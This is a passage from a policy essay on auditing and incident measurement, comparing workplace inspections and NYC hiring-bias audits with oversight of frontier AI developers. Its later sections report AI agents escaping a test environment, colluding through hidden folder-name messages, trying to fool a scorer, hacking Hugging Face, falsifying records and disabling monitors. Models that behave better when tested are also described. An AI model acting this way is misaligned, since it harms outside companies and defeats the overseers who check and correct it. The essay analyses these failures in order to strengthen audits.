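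Cal/OSHA chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't know which others could have been chosen, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for rating research, therefore calls the study nonexperimental and its evidence moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

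### The federal trial

The same researchers then studied a larger lottery, run by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme aimed inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and chose among many of them by lottery. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that it covered 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010.

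Being chosen by lottery for inspection reduced injuries that kept workers off the job by 3% over about four years. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the estimated effect of an inspection was a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections did nothing, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time. The study found no significant effect on business outcomes.

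These estimates are probably too low. Within three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, so the comparison group got some of the benefit. Dividing 3% by the 56-point gap in inspection rates gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023), the published version, estimates 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. Its longer follow-up and better adjustment for later inspections may explain why its estimate is higher than 5%.

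The federal result is consistent with the Californian one, whose confidence interval includes 3% and 4%. The studies also measured different things. The Californian study counted all compensation claims at small, single-site firms, while the federal study counted serious injuries in OSHA's data, which depend on what employers record. If inspections led employers to record more injuries, the federal study would understate the benefit.

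Inspections look like good value even on the lower estimate of injuries prevented. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one. These figures exclude employers' repair costs.

Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose where inspections would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected injuries would have done nearly as well. But the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that targeting by injury rate alone misses firms that hide their injuries. With a few random inspections, those firms would still risk being inspected.

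### What inspectors and private auditors can do

| | Government inspector | Private auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A legal right, though an employer can insist on a warrant | Needs the company's agreement |
| Penalties | Can start proceedings that lead to fines | Can refuse a certificate |
| Visits | Rare at most workplaces | As often as someone pays for them |
| Expertise | Usually spread across many industries | Can specialise, but skill varies |
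| Main outside pressure | Politicians and budgets | Clients and fees |

The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, counted 1,651 workplace safety inspectors in its 2026 report, 618 federal and 1,033 state (Gaulin (2026), in *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*). They cover 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 each. The federation calculates that OSHA could inspect each workplace only once every 191 years, according to the Kalmanovitz Initiative. Dangerous workplaces are inspected far more often than that average suggests, but a company with no recent accidents can expect to wait a very long time.

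OSHA counted 812 federal inspectors at the end of September 2024 and 629 a year later, according to Esola (2026) in *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*. The agency conducted 20% fewer inspections from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*. OSHA's head, David Keeling, said the agency aimed to fill 180 vacancies.

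OSHA is also putting more weight on cooperation. Members of its Voluntary Protection Programs pass an on-site evaluation and then become exempt from routine inspections (Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*). OSHA reports that members have injury rates far below average. But Levine points out that members must have below-average rates to join and stay, so the comparison can't show that the programs make anyone safer.

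Private auditors can cover routine hazards at far more workplaces than government inspectors can, but inspectors are essential where a company won't let an auditor in or ignores the findings. Even a small agency could check the auditors by having inspectors revisit a random sample of audited workplaces, as long as it could punish auditors who reported falsely.

### Third-party audits at chemical plants

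The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to combine public rules with private auditors. Its Risk Management Program covers plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and these plants may normally audit themselves. EPA adopted a rule in January 2017 that required third-party audits after certain accidents, repealed it in 2019, and restored the requirement in 2024.

Under the 2024 rule, a plant that has had a reportable accident must hire a third party for its next compliance audit. The auditor must be impartial and may not profit from the result beyond the fee. Anyone who has recently advised the company or designed or built equipment for it is ineligible, and the auditor must wait two years before selling it other services or taking a job there. A senior company officer must then certify a plan for dealing with the findings. The rule gives the auditor less to gain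 from keeping the client, but the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

Industry groups object to the cost and worry that few people both know a particular chemical process well and have no recent ties to the company. The second objection has some force, since an auditor who doesn't understand the process can be as useless as a biased one. Workers have other reasons for concern, because an outside auditor may know less about a plant than its operators do, and an audit that starts after an accident comes too late to protect the people who were hurt.

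EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published in February, proposes changes to employee participation and cuts to requirements that duplicate others or lack specific data showing that they reduce accidents. But companies have until May 2027 to comply with the audit requirement, so there has been little chance to collect data on whether it works.

Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes EPA's two options. One would abolish the audits. The other would require them only after two reportable accidents within five years, drop the cooling-off period, and end the remaining programme after ten years.

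The second option would exempt most of the plants the 2024 rule would cover. A plant that averages one reportable accident every ten years has a 39% chance of at least one in five years, but only a 9% chance of two or more. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases that killed or injured people have risen by nearly 50% in recent years.

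EPA took comments until 10 April 2026 and appears not to have issued a final rule since. The 2024 requirement therefore remains law in late 2026, but plant managers have good reason to doubt that it will ever apply.

### A regulator for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This non-profit could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards, but the non-profit should be able to move as fast as a private organisation. Until it exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of auditors' work.

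The new body could check more thoroughly than the PCAOB does. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it could review every major audit instead of a sample. Auditors would have to keep their test questions and the model's answers so the regulator could rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model.

The PCAOB's recent history also shows how such a body could weaken. If one agency can replace the body's whole board and cut its budget, auditors may expect leniency after the next election. Fixed, staggered terms would help, as long as the law limited early dismissal. Public companies and accounting firms fund the PCAOB, according to Cooley's *The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger*. A similar levy on AI would fall on very few developers, so it would need to be compulsory. Otherwise, one company could greatly reduce the budget by refusing to pay. Congress could also let the body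 seek fines in federal court, a power the PCAOB lacks.

Revoking an auditor's accreditation would be difficult while so few firms are qualified. If only three could audit a frontier developer, disqualifying one would remove a third of them. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties, which would allow smaller penalties. A firm that mishandled a cybersecurity test could lose its endorsement for that work but continue other audits.

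## What can be measured about AI systems and what follows from it

A regulator of AI auditors would eventually want to know whether audits make AI systems safer. Researchers could count injuries to test whether workplace inspections in California improved safety, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the injury rate.

Injury rates are based on hours worked, but hours don't suit AI agents well, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. One agent may do more in an hour than another does in a day, and a developer can run thousands at once. The number of tasks is probably a better denominator. Suppose one developer records 12 incidents in 3 million tasks and another records 6 in 500,000. The second has half as many incidents but three times the rate, at 12 per million tasks against 4. It could lower its rate to 4 without preventing any incidents, by giving its agents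 another million tasks too trivial to cause any.

### Five candidates for an AI injury rate

| Measure | Who records it | Denominator | How to improve the figure without improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | Mostly the developer | Tasks, users or months of use | Define "incident" narrowly, or stop looking |
| Test scores | The developer or an outside evaluator | Questions or attempts | Train on similar questions, or publish only the best run |
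| Safeguard failures | The developer or hired attackers | Attempts to get past the safeguard | Add feeble attempts |
| Security breaches | Whoever notices, often the victim | Systems exposed, or months of exposure | Keep poor logs |
| Group differences in decisions | The company using the system, or its auditor | Applicants in each group | Combine jobs, or leave out small groups |

Incidents and breaches are counted only if someone notices them. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a break-in in July 2026. The search showed that a contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online several months before, and that Anthropic's own models had then hacked three other companies. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Before that search, an honest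 count of these break-ins would have been zero. A developer that searches its logs carefully can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

Test scores are easy to collect, but the developer often chooses the instructions, the number of attempts and the version of the model, so it can raise a score without changing the product its customers use. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

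The failure rate of a safeguard is closer to what a relying party needs, but it can still mislead. Suppose a filter stops 99% of requests for help with building a weapon. Someone who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it, if the attempts are independent. The developer could also raise the figure to 99.9% by adding thousands of clumsy requests to the test that any filter would stop. An evaluator should therefore report the percentage along with how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

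Companies can test their monitoring in a similar way, by planting violations and counting how many the monitor catches. If staff plant 200 forbidden actions among an agent's ordinary work and the monitor flags 188 of them, it has missed 6%. Staff can calculate this rate without waiting for an accident because they know exactly how many violations they planted. The result is much less informative if the people who built the monitor also chose the violations.

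Group differences in decisions have the best records of the five. A company that screens job applicants knows how many people applied and how many it rejected, but often doesn't know their race.

### Computing an impact ratio

New York City has tried to turn these records into a public measure of bias. Its Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score or classify candidates and substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers that use these tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023.

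The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool screens applicants from two groups for two jobs:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
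| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 205 of 400 (51%) | 0.93 |

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The ratio for the sales job is well below that. If the auditor combines the two jobs, the published figure no longer shows the problem.

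*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets employers rely on an audit that uses data pooled from several companies with the same tool, even if those companies were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer normally has to contribute its own data to the pool, but a first-time user of the tool doesn't. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

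Pooling data across positions has hidden racial disparities within individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Over the whole dataset, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The study then examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. In 10.6% of these positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and statistically significant, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Most applicants in the dataset hadn't stated their race, so the study may have missed other affected positions.

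Pooling matters less because the law sets no minimum ratio. DCWP confirms in its guidance that an employer doesn't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. The employer in the example could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool for sales jobs. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to bring a case under one of them.

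### What employers published

Late in 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer that gives a tool's score less weight than some other factor may fall outside the law, and only the employer knows how much weight it gives. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

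The missing denominator also makes the published ratios hard to interpret, because the reports may not be typical of hiring tools. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer in the study had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

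An employer with a poor ratio has a financial reason to hide it. The city's fine for not publishing it is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit that relies on the published ratio could cost a large company much more.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

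This was effectively a backcheck of the regulator, which did badly. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that it received very few. A rejected applicant usually can't tell that an algorithm was involved, let alone that its audit was missing, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

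DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department also had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among its early priorities. These changes should make it riskier to skip an audit, but they don't define what score counts as failing. A City Council bill would have created a working group to advise on passing criteria for hiring tools, but it lapsed at the end of the session (NYC Council, 2024).

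Since January 2026, by contrast, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The law makes employers liable for the outcome but doesn't require the yearly audit that might reveal it. A law that combined liability with a yearly audit would give employers a reason to reduce the difference between groups as well as calculate it, provided that auditors measured each job separately.

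### Duties to report incidents

Frontier AI developers have separate duties to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act already require these reports, and New York State's RAISE Act will require them from the beginning of 2027.

| | California | New York State | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
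| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's files or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it happens outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could easily have several alarming near misses in a year and conclude that none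 met the definition.

The European definition covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It is broader than California's, but it also depends mostly on harm that has already happened.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. If a hidden incident has a 5% chance of coming to light, California's maximum fine costs the developer $50,000 on average. A European fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. At the same odds, that maximum fine would cost the company €30 million on average.

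These duties will produce a count of incidents, but probably not a rate, because the laws don't require developers to publish how many tasks their models performed. California also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so buyers won't be able to use them to compare developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, saying that its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

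OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains how the attack developed. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To pass, an agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because no one could exploit the flaw.

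OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software through the same internal system. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages there in folder names, and others found them. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their transcripts show that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI hadn't built that check. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and on 11 July the search led them to attack Hugging Face.

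Early accounts, including Freedman and Hadfield's, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. This affects the remedy, because securing the answers wouldn't have removed the agents' reason to attack.

The investigation produced several numbers:

- About 1,200 agents used the message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
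- About 700 of them, or 58%, joined the attack.
- In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record, always on a small scale.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them used the board. The 7% figure comes from transcripts of agents that had used the board, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general. The researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

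OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free model credits. The researchers state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice, once to answer questions about its data and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. But they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

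### What OpenAI changed

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The METR investigation doesn't confirm any of this, because it didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes. It also didn't cover earlier incidents during training or a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems.

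In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The July fixes may have been inadequate, or OpenAI may have begun to look harder and found problems it would previously have missed. A count of reported failures can't show which explanation is right, but testing the monitor with planted violations could. If the monitor caught 80% of them in July and 95% in October, the monitoring had probably improved even though the reports sounded worse.

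Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar attacks. An auditor should therefore examine how a developer trains its agents as well as how it confines them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this made the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports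 that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

The lawsuit could cost OpenAI far more than the fine for a late incident report, and it concerns the company's conduct as well as its paperwork. But no court has yet decided whether a break-in during testing can amount to a public nuisance, so other developers can't tell what a similar incident would cost them.

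Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A total like this gives an attack by 700 agents the same weight as any other incident. Insurers face the same problem with injuries, so they base experience rating on both the number and the size of claims. An AI incident rate would need something similar, such as separate counts for incidents that reached an outside company and those that stayed within the developer's systems.

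Boone's report also shows that the complaint uses OpenAI's disclosure about disabled monitoring against the company. The state can hardly be expected to ignore a public admission, but another developer's lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer, as employers in New York City seem to have concluded about bias audits. A much larger penalty for concealment would reduce this incentive, as it would the incentive to hide injuries.

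### Rare disasters and frequent near misses

Some people doubt that penalties or insurance premiums in AI can be based on outcomes, because serious harms are too rare or too new, and they are right about catastrophes. If six developers each went a year without a catastrophe, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one every two years at each company. The record also goes out of date quickly, since next year's models may be able to do things that this year's can't. Freedman and Hadfield add that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk to base a price on.

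Control failures are already common enough to count. They include agents leaving a test environment, falsifying records or switching off a monitor. Suppose a developer expects 40 escapes in a million test runs and then makes a change. If the change did nothing, the chance of seeing 20 or fewer escapes in the next million runs would be about one in 2,700. A million runs could therefore provide good evidence that the change worked.

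That calculation assumes that escapes happen independently, which they didn't in July. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages for days, so they should count as one event. If 30 of a developer's 40 escapes came from one message board, the developer has only 11 independent events, and it would be much harder to tell whether a later fall in that number was luck.

Near misses also have to share causes with a disaster to help predict it. BP could have learned a good deal about the tower at Texas City from its repeated overfilling, but nothing from the company's falling injury rate. Similarly, counting a chatbot's rude replies probably won't help predict a cyberattack. Cases where an agent disables its monitor are much more relevant, because an agent might well have to disable its monitor before it could do serious damage.

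The counts are good enough to justify some consequences now. A developer could be required to repair each control failure by a deadline, prove the repair to an outsider, and pay for any damage to companies such as Hugging Face. But the counts aren't good enough to rank developers or set their insurance premiums. Each company uses its own definitions, and some search their logs more carefully than others, so ranking them now would mostly reward those that search least.

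A fine for every recorded near miss would also give developers a reason to stop looking. Penalties for hiding incidents or leaving known faults unrepaired would give them less reason to stop, but only if an outsider could find what a developer had left out. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to reproduce incidents, interview staff and search training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred. An auditor with that access could draw a random sample of agent transcripts, count the control failures in it, and compare the result with the developer's reported number.

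## Who should hire the auditors of AI developers

A developer is unlikely to welcome an auditor who finds more control failures than it has reported, and if it chose that auditor, it can choose another the next year. The six US companies that have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 appear free to choose their own.

### The White House accord

The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, but the White House's later statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

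Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
- An independent external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

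The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord creates no new legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which gives the companies until 31 December to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". They must also announce a plan for their technical controls by that day. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same date the companies "will aim" to have a board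 committee review their compliance.

The auditor could start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. The auditor might help write them, but then it would be checking its own work.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could also assess them. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dated commitments also don't require anyone to publish the results or set a penalty for bad results.

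A company could meet its deadline for hiring an auditor by hiring a friendly firm on 31 December to examine one control. The firm could then finish in 2028 and send a short report to the board, which could keep it private.

The accord doesn't supply detailed criteria either, and auditors have few existing ones to use. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't easily tell which evaluators are competent. That weakens the argument that an auditor's reputation will keep it honest.

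An easy improvement would be for a committee of the developer's board to hire the auditor. US law has required this for the financial audits of listed companies since 2002. The directors still represent the company, but they are less likely than the managers running a model's launch to mind a finding that delays the launch.

### The auditors named so far

Anthropic began choosing evaluators before it signed the accord. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down and let outsiders embedded in each company verify the slowdown. A week later Anthropic had picked the consulting firm Accenture, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026).

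In October, Anthropic named METR and SecureBio as auditors alongside Accenture, and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Hugging Face would bring recent experience of such an attack, but it hosts models that compete with Anthropic's. The other five signatories don't appear to have announced their auditors yet.

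It isn't clear whether METR counts towards the December deadline. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement mentions only hiring an auditor, and METR doesn't take cash from developers. A strict reading would favour Accenture, which Anthropic can pay, over METR, which has less financial reason to please Anthropic.

METR's team has what Anthropic calls "employee-like access". Krywko quotes two critics of such arrangements in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors who go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. But Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and an auditor can't question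 the staff closely without getting to know them.

Employee-like access may also change how the model behaves. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, though the average effects were small. An evaluator who works only through a staff account might see better behaviour than a customer would, which is another reason to also test from an ordinary account.

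### Licensed verifiers that developers hire

The accord leaves each company to decide what a good audit is. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want government to make that decision and license private bodies to do the checking. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this approach "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed a version called "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

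Independent verification organisations are meant to address a weakness of government. Officials usually understand frontier models less well than the people building them, and a law that required a particular test might be out of date within a year. Under this system, government would set only the result it wants, such as an acceptably low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and competing verifiers would develop the tests. A verifier with a better method could win business without waiting for a new law, and government could withdraw the licences of verifiers that did poor work.

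Supporters also want verifiers to do more than check paperwork. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares their work to an independent crash test, with verifiers using their own tools to examine the models.

The developer would typically choose a licensed verifier and pay its fee. The developer could presumably also decline to renew the contract, although the government could end the verifier's whole business by revoking its licence. A verifier that wrongly approved a dangerous model might lose its licence, but most of the damage would fall on other people.

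The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls it a key design flaw to let developers choose their own verifiers, because verifiers then have a financial reason to approve the companies that pay them. Competition among verifiers improves testing methods if developers want the most accurate one. But licensing alone wouldn't prevent auditor shopping, since a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

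Fathom itself accepts that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification than to the compulsory checks it wants for catastrophic risks. A company that volunteers presumably wants a certificate that customers will believe, while a company that has no choice may only want to get the check over with.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside check.

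Every large frontier developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it followed its own published safety framework. A company would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, but the developer could pay the auditor for its work. The auditor would therefore still have a financial reason to want to be rehired the next year.

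Very large developers would also need assessments by a licensed IVO. The thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

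A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, submit their testing methods, name any subcontractors and report their funding sources. Depending on how the Under Secretary interpreted independence, these requirements could exclude a consulting firm that earns large fees from AI developers, or a non-profit whose donors have invested in those developers.

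The bill's best feature is that an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO would therefore have a reason to report serious faults even when doing so might displease the client.

The threat weakens as the chance of exposure, p in the earlier model of the auditor's choice, falls. Suppose an honest report has a 60% chance of losing the client, and a bad approval comes to light only if a disaster happens, which has a 1% chance. Honesty would then be more profitable only if the verifier's licence were worth at least 60 times as much to it as the client. No verifier could have that much to lose in a market of perhaps half a dozen very large developers. For the threat to work, government would have to recheck the assessments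 rather than wait for a disaster.

Even a recheck might not settle whether a verifier was wrong. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose one verifier thinks a model has a one in 10,000 chance of enabling a terrible attack and another thinks the chance is one in 1,000. Both must also estimate the value of the medical research that the model might speed up. Either could approve or reject the model in good faith, so a verifier could easily favor the client unconsciously. The bill's regulations should turn this weighing of risks and benefits into specific tests wherever possible.

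The bill gives government more power over a dangerous model than the accord does. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers, so a weak federal system could displace a stronger state one.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill looks unlikely to pass for now. The House referred it to committee in July, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation and that Congress remains at an impasse.

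### What legal protection does to the incentives

Some states have offered legal protection to developers that submit to verification. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have let developers earn protection from tort liability (liability for harm to other people) by meeting standards set by a private body that the attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in 2026.

Connecticut passed a more cautious law that spring. It creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Participation is voluntary, and the state sets the safety outcomes. According to AI Frontiers, certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has so far only ordered a study.

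Legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification, but it can also make them want a lenient verifier. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, and a safeguard costing $4 million a year would remove the risk. Without legal protection, the developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, so a verifier who recommends the safeguard saves the developer $6 million a year.

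With a complete shield, the developer pays no damages once it has the certificate. It then spends $4 million if the verifier insists on the safeguard and nothing if the verifier overlooks the problem. If certification only halves the developer's damages, the unrepaired model still costs it an average of $5 million a year, so it is better off buying the safeguard. Connecticut's partial protection is therefore safer than a complete shield, provided that courts don't treat the certificate as decisive.

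The verifiers' own liability is just as important. Fathom reports that the question of who would pay if a system passed an independent evaluation and later caused harm is almost entirely unresolved. Unlimited liability might keep small verifiers out of the market, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But with no liability, a careless verifier would lose only its reputation and perhaps its licence. A reasonable compromise would be to make verifiers liable for careless work up to a fixed amount and require them to insure against that liability.

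### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of letting developers hire their own verifiers. A developer would have to insure against the harm its models cause to others. The insurer would assess the risk before setting a price, and would lose its own money if it misjudged that risk.

An insurer has a stronger incentive than an auditor to find dangerous faults, because an auditor who misses one usually keeps the fee, while an insurer may have to pay the victims. The insurer also hires the inspector, which makes the inspection closer to the second-party audits that did well at the apparel brand. The insurer can refuse cover to a developer that won't let its inspectors in, and the developer couldn't legally operate without cover.

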